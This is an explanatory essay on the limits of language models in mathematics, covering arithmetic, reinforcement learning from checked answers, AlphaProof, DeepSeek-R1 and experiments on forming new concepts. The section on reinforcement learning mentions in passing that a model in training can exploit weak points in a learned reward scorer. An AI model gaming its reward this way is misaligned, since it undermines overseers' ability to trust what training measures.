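Writing the answer from left to right also makes addition harder for a model. The sum of 4,998 and 5,001 is 9,999, but the sum of 4,999 and 5,001 is 10,000, so the last digits of the numbers being added can affect the first digit of the answer. If the model writes the answer backward, each digit depends only on two digits and a carry, as in the method children learn at school.

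Longer numbers are also harder to add because the model has to line up digits that are far apart. Transformers mark each token with its position in the text, and a model trained on short numbers has never had to match digits across such distances. In 2024 McLeish and colleagues gave each digit a label for its position within its own number. Their best networks trained on numbers of up to 20 digits and could then add 100-digit numbers with up to 99% accuracy. Such changes work best when developers make them before training. Ni concludes that for existing models, the more reliable options are further training on varied examples and written steps.

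The form of the steps also matters. When Abbe and colleagues trained a model on rings that required six steps, it failed on rings that required 12. They then gave it only the question and its current position at each step, instead of everything it had written. The model now had to learn only one kind of step, which it could repeat as many times as necessary. The same approach worked for addition, where networks trained on numbers of up to 10 digits could add 18-digit numbers.

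Ni tested leading models from early 2026 on 44 combinations of tasks and number formats, such as adding fractions or comparing decimals. The table gives the percentage of answers that were exactly right:

| Model | Shorter numbers | Longer numbers |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 76.6 | 40.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 82.2 | 50.0 |
| Gemini 3, minimal thinking | 92.5 | 63.4 |
| Gemini 3, high thinking | 86.4 | 85.0 |

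Gemini 3 is the most informative case, because the same model was tested with and without a long chain of thought. The chain almost eliminated the performance drop on longer numbers, but used 21 times as many tokens. On those numbers, it improved calculation by about 29 percentage points, but improved tasks such as comparing numbers or converting formats by only about 9. Written steps can make up for missing computation, but they help less when the model has misread the number.

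### Failures that resemble human working memory

Some of the models' mistakes look a lot like human forgetting. *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* (Song, Han and Goodman, 2026) reviews several, including what psychologists call proactive interference, in which old information interferes with recall of new information. Wang and Sun (2025) tested this by giving models texts that repeatedly changed the value of each item in a list, then asking for the latest values. These were still in the context window, close to the question, but the more often the values had changed, the more often models answered with an old one. According to Song and colleagues, this interference affects models much more than people. The mistakes resemble those in Oberauer's experiments, where people remembered the words but forgot which went where.

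He and colleagues tested models on a task that would strain anyone's working memory. The prompt described an object with 60 possible orientations, gave a series of rotations, and included tables showing where each rotation leads from every orientation. The model had to name the final orientation. Each model got 200 problems for each number of rotations and could write up to 2,048 tokens. Qwen3-32B got 62% right with four rotations, but only 7.5% with 12. When the models had to answer without writing out steps, none got more than 3% right for any number of rotations.

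He and colleagues treat this as a test of sequential work, but a lack of layers is unlikely to explain the failures with four rotations. Their own four-layer networks could follow about 30 moves, and Qwen3-32B has many more layers. Without written steps, the model also did just as badly on a version where the order of the rotations makes no difference. It probably had trouble finding the right entries in the tables, a task it had not specifically trained for. When it could write out its steps, the 2,048-token limit may have cut some of its work short.

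Memory-like failures also vary widely between models. On one set of questions about lists of numbers, Ni found that GPT-5.4 answered 98.3% correctly and Claude Opus 4.6 only 33.9%. We would not expect such a gap if all transformers had a small fixed working memory like a person's. Differences in training, number format or the details of attention are more likely causes.

### Older failures that models have overcome

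The 2023 paper "Faith and Fate", by Dziri and colleagues, became a standard reference for the view that transformers cannot really reason. In its tests, GPT-4 got only 59% of three-digit multiplications right, and accuracy fell as problems required more dependent steps. The paper argued that small errors would add up. If each step is right 99% of the time and mistakes go uncorrected, a 100-step calculation comes out right only 37% of the time.

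The arithmetic is correct, but models can now correct many of their own mistakes. Leech and colleagues roughly estimate that the chains behind OpenAI's October results were at least a million tokens long. If models made one fatal, uncorrected error per 100,000 tokens on average, only about one such chain in 22,000 would succeed.

The architecture can also learn multiplication. In 2024 Deng and colleagues trained GPT-2 Small, a model from 2019, on multiplications with all the steps written out, then gradually removed the steps. The model could then multiply two nine-digit numbers with up to 99% accuracy without writing any steps, whereas ordinary training had not got it past four digits. A current model does not need this skill, because it can get the exact product by running one line of code.

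Some recent models are also less affected by small changes to a problem. In 2024, changing the numbers in school word problems, as the GSM-Symbolic test does, noticeably lowered many models' scores. GPT-5.4 gets 96.8% of the test's problems right, and 94.3% when they contain an extra condition. But Gemini 3 with minimal thinking got only 26.4% of the basic version right.

### Which limits belong to the architecture

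Of these limits, only the cap on sequential work before each token comes from the transformer itself, and no training method can remove it. It matters most when a model has to answer immediately or check someone else's reasoning in a single pass. A model that grades a proof this way can confirm small steps, but it cannot reliably check a step that omits a long calculation. Developers can relax the limit by letting the model run some of its layers repeatedly. Merrill and Sabharwal (2025) showed that about log n repetitions are enough for the cup game and for checking whether two points in a network are connected.

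Most mistakes in long multiplication come from using a model without written steps or tools. Problems with number formats come from design choices that developers can change in the next model, and the parity puzzle is hard because the model is trained by gradient methods on answers alone. These findings fit the view that AI systems and humans face different limits, but none of these limits would hold a model that can write and run programs to near the human level.

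People are also limited in what they can work out quickly. The computer scientist Jerome Feldman pointed out in the 1980s that neurons take several milliseconds to respond, so the brain can carry out only about 100 steps in a row in half a second. Problems that require more steps take people longer, and they often need paper to solve them.

Some problems may require any machine to work through many steps in sequence, such as evaluating 1,000 logical operations that each depend on the one before. Most researchers believe that no amount of parallel hardware can greatly reduce the number of steps for problems of this kind. Humans and machines share this limit, but machines still have a large advantage because they can carry out each step much faster.

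## How training affects what a model can learn

A transformer that can write out its steps and run programs has no architectural limit near the human level, but its training could still leave it at that level. If pretraining can only teach a model to write like a mathematician, the model should end up about as good at mathematics as the people it learned from.

### Imitating people

Suppose a question comes up thousands of times in homework forums, and 60% of the replies are right. A model that learns exactly how often each answer appears gives the right one a probability of 60%. If it then picks its own answers in proportion to these probabilities, it is wrong as often as the people were. *Transcendence* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) proves more generally that if everyone in the data contributes equally to every question, a model that reproduces their answers in this way cannot score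 higher on average than the best of them.

But developers can make a model favor its most probable answers more strongly by lowering a setting called the temperature. At a temperature of 1, the model chooses answers in proportion to their probabilities, and near 0 it almost always chooses the most probable one. In the homework example, lowering the temperature would raise accuracy on that question from 60% to nearly 100% without further training. Zhang and colleagues compare this to a majority vote among the people in the data. Lowering the temperature can also combine different kinds of expertise. If an algebraist guesses at random in geometry and a geometer guesses at random in algebra, their wrong guesses are spread over many answers, so the correct answer is the most common one in both subjects and the model can outperform both people.

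The researchers tested this on chess. They trained small transformers on games from the website Lichess between players below a certain rating. The models saw the moves and results but not the rules. With the temperature close to 0, models trained on players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both reached a rating of about 1500. A third model, trained on players rated up to 1500, did not surpass those players. Games between the stronger players varied less, which probably left fewer individual mistakes for the vote to remove. Lowering the temperature helped most in a small number of positions, where it presumably kept the model from blundering.

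A majority vote removes mistakes that differ from person to person, but it makes common mistakes more frequent. In the puzzle about regions in a circle, a model that follows the majority would almost always give 32 instead of 31. For an open problem, the data contains no correct solutions to vote for. Zhang and colleagues say their results show only the removal of errors and give no evidence of new abstract reasoning.

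Predicting text can also require more skill than writing it. An author can quickly multiply two large primes and write the product followed by its factors. To predict the factors from the product, a model would have to factor the number, which is much harder. So human text does not set a strict upper limit on what a model could learn by predicting it. But a model can get a low average loss without learning to factor large numbers, because predicting text very rarely requires it.

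### Learning from checked attempts

Developers mainly use reinforcement learning to take models beyond imitation. In mathematics they often let a program do the scoring, which researchers call reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. One common version works as follows:

1. Developers give the model a problem whose answer they know.
2. The model writes a group of attempts, for example 16. They differ because the temperature is well above 0.
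3. A program compares each final answer with the correct one and gives a score of 1 or 0.
4. The training procedure makes the tokens in the better attempts more likely and those in the worse attempts less likely. Then it moves on to other problems.

The size of each adjustment depends on a number called the advantage:

advantage = (score − average score of the group) / standard deviation of the group's scores

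If four of the 16 attempts are right, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Each correct attempt has an advantage of 0.75 / 0.43 ≈ 1.73, and each wrong one has −0.25 / 0.43 ≈ −0.58. If only one attempt is right, its advantage is 3.87, so a rare success has a large effect.

If all 16 attempts are wrong, every score equals the average, so every advantage is 0. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, point out that the model then learns nothing from the scores, even though these are the problems it has most to learn from. It also learns nothing from problems it always solves. The table gives the chance that a group contains at least one success.

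| Success rate per attempt | With 16 attempts | With 512 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 15% | 99% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1.6% | 40% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.0016% | 0.05% |
| 0 | 0% | 0% |

Giving a model more attempts at hard problems helps, but soon requires too much computation. Starting with problems the model sometimes solves and making them harder as it improves, much as schools do, requires less. Researchers call such a sequence a curriculum.

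Suppose a model picks the right step in a proof half the time. It completes a five-step proof in one of 32 attempts, so a group of 16 attempts has a 40% chance of containing a success. It would complete a 100-step proof about once in 10³⁰ attempts, so in practice it would never succeed. But if training on short proofs raises its accuracy to 90% per step, it can complete 20-step proofs 12% of the time and learn from those. At 99% per step, it completes the 100-step proof 37% of the time. This example is simplified, because different steps in real proofs require different skills.

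The method also needs a reliable scorer. For tasks such as writing, developers often train a second model to predict which answers people prefer, and use it as the scorer. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to reinforcement learning, warns that such a scorer is only an approximation, and that the model in training can find its weak points. A program that compares answers is harder to fool, but a right answer can still come from bad reasoning, as with the odd numbers.

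### DeepSeek-R1 and AlphaProof

The Chinese company DeepSeek used this method to train DeepSeek-R1-Zero. In *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) argue that a model trained to copy human reasoning cannot do better than its examples and may miss better ways to reason that are unlike ours. They therefore applied reinforcement learning directly to a pretrained model, without first fine-tuning it on worked solutions. A program checked the final answers and the format, and the model could reason in any way.

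Training ran for 10,400 steps, each with 16 attempts at each of 32 questions, for a total of about 5.3 million attempts. The model's score on the 2024 AIME, an American high school math competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, well above the average human competitor's. Taking the most common of several answers raised the score to 86.7%. The model's chains of thought also grew longer, and it increasingly checked its work and tried other approaches. At one point, it suddenly began to use the word "wait" much more often when reconsidering a step.

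R1-Zero's chains of reasoning were hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese. DeepSeek therefore began training the finished model, DeepSeek-R1, with several thousand examples of more readable reasoning. R1 scored 79.8% on the AIME, slightly higher than R1-Zero, but on a Chinese olympiad it scored 78.8%, compared with 88.1% for R1-Zero. The lower score is only weak evidence that human examples hold a model back, because the two models also differed in other ways.

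Google DeepMind's AlphaProof uses Lean instead of a list of correct answers. *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes a transformer with 3 billion parameters that suggests the next command in a Lean proof, such as "obtain" or "omega" in the proof about odd numbers. It also estimates how many steps remain. A search program tries the suggestions, Lean shows what is left to prove, and the search continues along the most promising paths. The network then learns from the successful proofs. The researchers discard failed attempts, so AlphaProof, like R1-Zero, learns nothing from a problem it never solves.

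The scheduler that manages AlphaProof's curriculum favors problems that are new or that the system solves only some of the time, and it gives lower priority to problems the system always or never solves. If an attempt fails, the next one can get a larger search. The main training took about 80,000 chip-days on Google's AI chips, the equivalent of 4,000 chips running for 20 days.

For especially hard problems, the researchers added another round of training. A language model wrote hundreds of thousands of variants of each problem, including special cases, generalizations and possible intermediate results, for AlphaProof to train on. The table shows the percentage of problems it solved from past International Mathematical Olympiads (IMO), excluding geometry, and from the Putnam, an American university competition.

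| Average computing per problem | IMO | Putnam |
|---|---|---|
| 2 chip-minutes of search | 33.2 | 27.9 |
| 12 chip-hours of search | 43.7 | 39.4 |
| 50 chip-days of training on variants | 53.9 | 45.5 |
| 500 chip-days of training on variants | 58.3 | 56.1 |

At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, AlphaProof solved three problems, including one that only five human contestants solved. It took two to three days on each. A separate system solved the geometry problem, and together they scored 28 out of 42 points, one short of a gold medal. Neither system solved the two combinatorics problems.

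Current models are far stronger than AlphaProof and R1, but these two systems show what different kinds of checks make possible. R1-Zero could train on problems written in ordinary text, but its scorer needed a known answer, so someone had to solve each problem first. AlphaProof used Lean, which can check a proof of a statement that no one has ever proved, though every problem had to be written in formal language.

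To learn a hard task through this kind of training, a model needs a verifier and either occasional success or easier problems that lead up to the task. A program can instantly check proposed factors of a 1,000-digit number, but that alone does not teach a model to find them. Guo and colleagues therefore go too far in expecting machines trained this way to surpass people at any task that a verifier can check effectively, however hard it is for people.

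### Whether reinforcement learning adds new abilities

Reinforcement learning strengthens attempts that the model itself produced, so it might only make the model more reliable at things it could already do. That would leave the model within limits set by pretraining. To test this, researchers use pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k attempts is correct. If each attempt at a problem succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − p)^k.

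Suppose a pretrained model solves each of two problems in 5% of attempts. After reinforcement learning, it solves one of them 90% of the time and the other never. Its pass@1 has risen from 5% to 45%, but its pass@256 has fallen from nearly 100% to 50%. Someone who asks only once would see a large improvement, although the model can now solve fewer problems.

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found this pattern in real models. They compared pretrained models of 7 to 32 billion parameters with versions trained further with reinforcement learning, on tests of mathematics, coding and visual reasoning. The reinforcement-learning versions did better with one attempt per problem, but the pretrained models overtook them when both had tens or hundreds of attempts. On the Minerva mathematics test, the pretrained 32-billion-parameter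 model solved about 9 percentage points more problems when both had 128 attempts. In another experiment, the share of training problems solved in one attempt rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while the share solved within 256 attempts fell.

Lucky guesses could explain part of this, but they are not the main explanation. Every AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses would include the right one about 64% of the time. To check for guessing, Yue and colleagues read the chains of thought for the hardest AIME problems that the original model had solved. For five of the six problems they could judge, at least one chain was correct. They also found the same pattern in coding, where passing every test by guessing is almost impossible. The pretrained models could already solve these problems, and training made the solutions more frequent.

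Other experiments suggest that such training can do more. Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, taught a model made-up functions that transform strings of letters. For instance, if one function reverses a string and another doubles it, applying both to "abc" gives "cbacba". The model first learned each function separately. Reinforcement learning on pairs of functions then taught it to combine functions in ways it had not seen, including more than two at a time. Ordinary next-token training on the same data did not, nor did reinforcement learning on single functions. The ability to combine functions also carried over to a different task, as long as the model already knew that task's basic operations.

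Yuan and colleagues think studies like Yue's reached a negative conclusion because they used tasks that the pretrained model could already do well with enough attempts. In *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025) tested a similar explanation with small models whose entire training data they controlled. They pretrained the models on arithmetic word problems with 2 to 10 operations, then trained them further with reinforcement learning on easier or harder problems. They counted a problem as solved only if every step was right.

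On problems with 2 to 10 operations, reinforcement learning raised pass@1 but not pass@128. On longer problems, it raised pass@128 by up to 42% when the training problems had 11 to 14 operations, which the pretrained model could occasionally solve. The gains disappeared when the training problems were far too hard. These results explain why the earlier studies disagreed. They are also what we would expect, since a model learns nothing from a group of attempts with identical scores.

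The amount of training matters too. ProRL continues reinforcement learning for thousands of steps, and *Aryabhata 2* (2026) reports that the model's reasoning can keep improving throughout. But in *BroRL* (2025), a model trained this way had stopped improving after 3,000 steps. Further training with 16 attempts per problem raised its scores only slightly and then lowered them. With 512 attempts per problem, its scores rose steadily and passed those of the 16-attempt method in about 35 fewer hours. So too little exploration caused at least part of the plateau. Better scores alone do not settle the dispute, though, since the pretrained model might have solved the same problems with enough attempts.

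Results from 2026 are still mixed, partly because researchers mean different things by a "new ability". In *Select and Improve*, Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026) trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters on arithmetic with unfamiliar symbols. In some problems, the model had to find the result of several operations on a given number, while in others it had to find the starting number from the result. The first kind is easiest to solve by working forward, and the second by working backward. The researchers showed some models only one strategy and others both, then trained them on longer problems with reinforcement learning.

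Models trained on only the forward strategy leveled off at about 60%, and those trained on only the backward strategy at about 50%. Models trained on both reached at least 95%, mainly because they learned which to use. Krishnamurthy and colleagues saw no new strategy appear in any model. *OMEGA* (2025) found that reinforcement learning greatly improved many individual mathematical skills, but accuracy usually stayed near zero on problems that required a new kind of solution.

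By contrast, *RL Post-Training Builds Compositional Reasoning Strategies*, a 2026 machine-learning conference paper, reports that a model learned to solve symbol puzzles by combining simple rewriting rules into longer strategies. Its pretrained version rarely solved these puzzles, even with far more attempts. In *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, Park, Kaur and Arora (2025) studied a game of combining numbers to reach a target, such as making 27 from 2, 3 and 7 with (2 + 7) × 3. After reinforcement learning, models could handle more numbers than in training and use arrangements of operations they had not seen, though they remained weak at some arrangements.

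Cai and colleagues combined reinforcement learning with a little teaching. In each of three rounds, a teacher model wrote solutions to 20 problems at or just beyond the limit of what the student model could solve in 256 attempts. The student learned from these solutions, then practiced on a wider range of problems. Averaged over five models and three mathematics tests, this method raised pass@256 by 9.8 percentage points over the original models, while ordinary reinforcement learning lowered it by 0.5. This shows that the limit can move, but the new ideas may have come from the teacher. Yue and colleagues had already found that a model can gain abilities by learning from a stronger one.

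The experiments show that reinforcement learning can build long solutions from skills a model already has, but they give little evidence that it creates a basic skill from nothing. Even within this limit, training can make a large practical difference. In the example of the 100-step proof, the model could already take every step before training, so in a sense training only changed probabilities. But that change allowed the model to find, in a few attempts, a proof it would otherwise practically never find.

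Most of these experiments also used small models and far less computing power than leading companies have. OpenAI's October 2026 results included solutions to problems that no person had solved, so the model could not have copied them from human text. But those results do not show how much of the model's ability came from pretraining and how much from reinforcement learning.

### Making new problems

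A model that improves through practice eventually runs out of suitable problems. People have written many textbook exercises but far fewer research problems with known answers, and a strong model soon solves most of the exercises every time. Developers therefore need to generate new problems automatically.

One way is to join old problems together. The sum of the first ten odd numbers is 100, and 100 has nine divisors, so we can ask how many divisors the sum of the first ten odd numbers has. A program can make many such problems and still know the answers. *Composition-RL* (2026) describes training on two-part problems of this kind and testing on three-part ones. Accuracy was higher than after training on the original problems:

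| Model size (parameters) | Trained on single problems | Trained on two-part problems |
|---|---|---|
| 4 billion | 40.3% | 69.4% |
| 8 billion | 46.4% | 73.7% |
| 14 billion | 70.1% | 80.4% |
| 30 billion | 58.5% | 78.4% |

Scores on ordinary mathematics tests improved too. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) likewise found that training on combined tasks improves the individual skills, while training on the individual skills may not be enough for the combined tasks. But a combined task only joins exercises together, so a model can get better at long chains of reasoning this way without learning any new mathematics.

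Translating ordinary problems into formal language gives a much larger supply of training problems. DeepMind used a language model to turn about a million ordinary problems into some 80 million Lean statements, with many versions of each problem. Nobody needed to know the answers, because AlphaProof tried to prove some statements and disprove others, and Lean checked the results. Even a bad translation was useful. If it omitted the condition that a number must be positive, the statement might become false, but AlphaProof could still practice by disproving it.

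Bad translations do less harm in training than in testing, but they still mean that the model practices different mathematics from what people intended. Shortly before the 2024 Olympiad, the translator correctly translated 60% of a sample of 50 olympiad problems on its first try, including 81% of the algebra problems but only 33% of those in combinatorics. With training on variants, AlphaProof had a similar gap, solving 73% of past olympiad problems in algebra and 20% in combinatorics. Poor translation may have contributed, though combinatorics could also be harder to prove in Lean. Either way, the weakness may have little to do with how hard people find the subject, which fits the view that AI systems and humans have different limits.

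AlphaProof had early versions of both things that Hilton thought a superhuman mathematician would need: a large supply of graded problems and a way to translate ordinary mathematics. It can also practice on problem variants that nobody has proved before.

People still influence which problems the model practices on. The variant generator learned from 791 examples of how to modify a problem, using familiar methods such as simplifying it or looking for an analogy. A program could also generate statements at random, but most would be false, trivial or of no use for anything else. Hubert and colleagues add that competition problems use a fixed set of known concepts, whereas research mathematics keeps adding new ones.

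### Learning from little data

Practice can partly make up for a lack of human examples. DeepMind taught AlphaProof to write Lean from about 300,000 proof steps in Mathlib. These came to roughly 5 million tokens, compared with the trillions that developers use for pretraining. AlphaProof then created most of its training data itself by finding proofs.

DeepMind also reused text. During pretraining, its network went through about 300 billion tokens of code and mathematics roughly 50 times. Repetition can make a network memorize its data instead of learning general rules. The researchers reduced this risk by hiding stretches of text for the network to fill in and by randomly switching off parts of the network during training. Cai and colleagues needed even less human-style instruction, only 60 worked solutions per model over the three rounds, though their models started with a lot of mathematical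 knowledge.

These methods get more out of limited data, but they do not make a model as sample-efficient as a person. R1-Zero made millions of attempts to become good at competition problems, while a talented student might solve a few thousand. So many attempts are practical because each one takes little compute and a program can check it. Poor sample efficiency is a more serious limit where data are scarce and attempts are hard to check.

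This could matter for young fields with few papers. Zhang, Neubig and Yue studied a simple version of the problem. They pretrained models mainly on word problems in one setting, with a small number of very short problems in another. A setting is the story around the arithmetic, such as animals in a zoo or teachers in a school. Reinforcement learning then included both settings equally. The model failed to transfer its skills to the second setting if that setting had made up 0% or 0.1% of the pretraining data. If it had made up 1%, the model could learn to solve even problems with 20 operations.

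So a model may need to know the basics of a field before practice helps. But the 1% figure cannot apply directly to research. Suppose a young field has 200 papers of 10,000 words each. Those 2 million words would be less than one in two million of the words in Olmo 3's pretraining text. If every field needed a 1% share, models could learn hardly any research specialty. The experiment used very small models that knew nothing except these word problems, but papers in a young field use a lot of language and mathematics that a large model already knows.

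Developers can also give scarce material more weight. Many add a stage between pretraining and reinforcement learning, called mid-training, in which the model continues to predict text but from a narrower selection. In the same study, using part of a fixed amount of compute for mid-training improved results on the hardest problems by 10.8% compared with reinforcement learning alone. The 200 papers could make up a large share of the mid-training text, or a user could put the most important ones in the context window.

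AlphaProof's training on variants comes closer to what Litt calls making friends with a new mathematical object. The system's parameters change as it works through many related examples. A mathematician might spend months on a few dozen examples, while AlphaProof used hundreds of thousands of variants for a single problem. It used examples very inefficiently, but the process took only days and did not require training a new model from scratch.

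This kind of practice requires someone to define the objects in Lean first. AlphaProof did not attempt the geometry problem in 2024 because Mathlib lacked some of what olympiad geometry requires, even though the subject is more than 2,000 years old. A young field may have no formal definitions, and the definitions its researchers use may change every few months. Models can now write much of the Lean code, but mathematicians still have to check the definitions.

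## Whether models can form new mathematical concepts

AlphaProof could only practice on objects that someone had already defined. If the inheritance view is right, models should be worse than people at coming up with new definitions. Knowing how people form new concepts helps in judging whether this is true.

### How human limits lead to new concepts

Heaviside's four equations are easier to keep in mind than Maxwell's original 20. Aenugu (2026) builds a general theory on such cases in *Mathematics for and by Human Cognition*. Mathematicians can hold only a few things in working memory, forget what they rarely use, and get bored and frustrated. When the old methods become too laborious, these weaknesses push them to look for a more compact way to describe the problem.

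John Napier's logarithms are one of Aenugu's examples. In 1614 Napier complained about the tedium of long multiplications and the mistakes they caused. Logarithms turn multiplication into addition. To multiply 1,000 by 100,000, we can write them as 10³ and 10⁵, add the exponents 3 and 5, and get 10⁸. With a table of exponents for all the numbers in between, an astronomer could replace a long multiplication with a few lookups and a sum.

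The concept of a group is another example. Mathematicians had formulas for solving equations that contain x², x³ or x⁴, but they repeatedly failed to find one for x⁵. They eventually stopped looking and studied how the solutions of an equation can be swapped with one another. This led to groups, which are now the standard way to describe symmetry throughout mathematics and physics.

Aenugu also argues that a small memory can make a search shorter. Suppose that we are looking for one item among 1,000. If we consider each one separately, we may need 1,000 comparisons. If we can consider only four at a time, we have to sort the items into four groups, divide each group into four smaller ones, and so on. Five levels are enough, because 4⁵ is 1,024. With four comparisons at each level, we need about 20 in total. In general, the number of comparisons is about

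C × log_C N

where N is the number of items and C is how many we can consider at once. With room for ten at a time, the search takes three levels and 30 comparisons.

The example assumes that the items are already sorted into groups and that we can tell which group contains the right one. This is true of a dictionary, which is in alphabetical order, but nobody has sorted the possible ideas for proving an open conjecture this way. A searcher with a large memory can also use a hierarchy, as databases do. People have to organize what they know because their memory is small, but a machine might do it just to save time.

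Organizing knowledge takes work too, so Aenugu gives a condition for when a new concept is worth looking for:

E[C_discover(r) + C*(X; R ∪ {r})] < E[C_solve | X, R]

Here X is the problem, R is the set of concepts the solver already has, and r is the new one. The left side is the expected effort of finding the new concept and then solving the problem with it. The right side is the expected effort of continuing without it. The solver does not know these values in advance, but can notice that each hour of work brings less progress than the last. According to Aenugu, boredom and frustration signal this slowdown.

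The condition is often too strict when applied to a single problem. Suppose that inventing logarithms and calculating the tables took 20,000 hours, and that each long multiplication then took ten minutes less. The tables would save time overall only after 120,000 multiplications, but Europe's astronomers had far more than that to do. Aenugu therefore adds that the value of a concept depends on how often people can reuse it.

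The theory is plausible, but its evidence consists of historical examples that Aenugu chose because a new concept appeared. We would also need to know how often mathematicians got stuck and invented nothing, and how often they invented something without being stuck. Aenugu acknowledges nobody has shown that boredom causes people to restructure a problem, and does not try to explain how they find the new concept. Researchers could test the theory directly by giving the same problems to groups with tighter and looser limits on memory or time, and comparing how many reusable concepts each group invents.

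### Whether machines face similar pressure

If Aenugu is right, the weaknesses that slow people down also help them, and a machine without those weaknesses might invent less. It could keep searching where a person would give up and think of something better. Aenugu cites studies in which language models repeat the same code within a program and reason at great length about very simple questions. Something like boredom might help the models, though Aenugu suspects that inventing concepts may also require a new architecture.

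But models also face constraints. Olmo 3's 6 trillion training tokens are roughly 24 terabytes of text, at about four characters per token, while the finished model takes up 64 gigabytes. The model cannot store all that text word for word, so training favors compact patterns that explain many sentences. During use, the context window can fill up, and every token costs money.

Reinforcement learning also favors concepts that shorten proofs, because shorter proofs are easier to complete. At 99% accuracy per step, a model completes a 100-step proof in 37% of attempts, but a 1,000-step proof in only about one in 23,000. Training would strongly reward a concept that shortened the longer proof to 100 steps, if the model came up with it at least once.

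Several of Aenugu's examples also have little to do with weak memory. Like human mathematicians, a machine with perfect memory would have failed to find a general formula for equations with x⁵, because no formula using only arithmetic and roots exists. It would also have failed to derive Euclid's parallel postulate from his other axioms, because the postulate does not follow from them. Mathematicians eventually invented new geometries in which the postulate is false.

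Machines probably face some pressure to form concepts, but it may begin at a different level of complexity. A person needs a new concept when an argument involves more than about four things at once, while a model can work with a definition that fills several pages. A model might therefore invent fewer concepts than people do, or concepts that people find hard to use.

### An experiment with zero

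In *Nothing from Something*, Zeng, Griffiths and Lake (2026) tested whether a language model can arrive at a concept missing from its training, using zero as the example. They trained networks on 10,000 sums such as 2 − 1 + 4 + 5 = 10, each with two to four single-digit numbers. The symbol 0 appeared only as the last digit of answers such as 10 and 20, never as a separate number. The networks then had to solve problems such as 3 − 3 and 4 + 9 − 5 + 0.

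The main network was the size of GPT-2 Small, with 124 million parameters. To test whether knowing a language helps, the researchers first pretrained one version on English web text. They removed mathematical symbols and nearly all digits but kept number words, so the text could mention "three apples" but contained no sums.

The networks became good at sums without zero, but none learned to handle zero until the training data included examples of it. They then improved quickly. With 64 problems containing zero, the network pretrained on text got more than 60% of the test right, and with 1,024 it got more than 90%. It needed on average 48.5% fewer examples to reach the same accuracy as a network without that pretraining.

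Zero may have been hard because it is at the end of the range of digits, rather than because of what it means. When Zeng and colleagues left out other digits instead, the networks did best with those in the middle, such as 4 and 5, and had the most trouble with 0 and 9, even though 9 requires no new concept for anyone who knows 8. In arithmetic with only eight digits, the hardest were 0 and 7. The researchers suggest that the networks can fill a gap between familiar digits but have trouble going beyond the last one. If so, the experiment mostly tests whether networks can extend a pattern.

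It is also weak evidence about leading models. The main network had to answer without writing any steps, and even the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 is about 260 times larger. Two models with a billion parameters also failed when given new symbols for the digits, but those are small by current standards too. People did not find zero easily either. The Babylonians lacked it around 1800 BC, and the Indian mathematician Brahmagupta wrote the first formal rules for it as a number in AD 628.

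The saving from pretraining suggests that some of the difficulty comes from what a model has learned before, which fits the view that AI systems and humans face different limits. Other evidence also suggests that models need more examples than people to pick up a concept. *Concept Generalization in Humans and Large Language Models* (Bazigaran and Sohn, 2025) tested OpenAI's o1-mini on a number game in which the player sees one or more numbers and judges which others belong with them. After a single number such as 15, people guessed that nearby numbers or multiples of 5 might belong. The model mostly stuck to the number it had seen, and needed several examples before it generalized well. This model is now old too, and the task was to recognize a concept rather than invent one.

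### Models that have not read the answer

Asking a leading model to invent zero would not test whether it can form new concepts, because its training data already includes zero. One solution is to train a model only on text that predates the concept being tested. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has proposed training a model on text up to 1911 and seeing whether it can discover general relativity, which Einstein completed in 1915.

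Researchers have started to build such models. Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026), in *Introducing talkie*, describe one with 13 billion parameters, trained on 260 billion tokens of English text from before 1931. They suggest testing whether it can come up with later inventions, such as Alan Turing's abstract computing machine of 1936, but have not reported doing so. They did test whether the model could learn to program from a few examples, although its training text predates digital computers. It wrote only one-line programs and small variations on the examples. For example, given a program that encoded a message by shifting every letter five places, it wrote the decoder by changing a plus sign to a minus.

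This is a reasonable use of an idea the model had never seen in that form, but it is a much smaller achievement than general relativity. Success or failure at a harder test would be difficult to interpret. The model has information about the United Nations and the division of Germany, so some later text must have got into its training data. If it described Turing's machine, the description might come from such text. If it failed, the cause might be scanning errors, which make old text much less useful for training. In one comparison, models trained on ordinary machine transcriptions learned only 30% as efficiently as models trained on human transcriptions.

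Old text is also scarce. In *A Language Model from 1913*, Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model on 54 billion tokens, less than a hundredth of what Olmo 3 was trained on. They tested its language ability and its knowledge of historical events. A model this weak could not discover general relativity, even if a stronger model of the same design could.

Another approach is to test current models on research problems that people solved only recently. *OpenFrontiers* (2026) gave models 40 such problems. They had three hours for each, no internet access, and had to produce a proof in Lean. Each model solved between zero and three. Some stopped after a few minutes, and when the researchers made them continue, the best result rose to seven. No model solved all 40 even when it could search the web for the solutions, so the low scores also reflect trouble with searching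 and writing formal proofs, not only with finding the idea.

*SciGame* (2026) tested whether old knowledge interferes with forming new ideas. Nine models had to work out scientific laws from four observations each. They succeeded 58.6% of the time on average with established laws, but every model scored zero when the laws were altered. The models were probably recognizing the familiar laws instead of discovering them, and their knowledge may have kept them from accepting the altered ones.

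That is some support for the inheritance view, but four observations may not be enough to identify an unfamiliar law, and a person who knew physics would also guess the usual law first. On a second set of altered laws, GPT-6 Astra improved from 9.7% to 16.7% when it could choose its own measurements, while some weaker models did no better or did worse. So a strong model can partly overcome its bias toward familiar laws if it can gather evidence against them.

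### The unit distance problem

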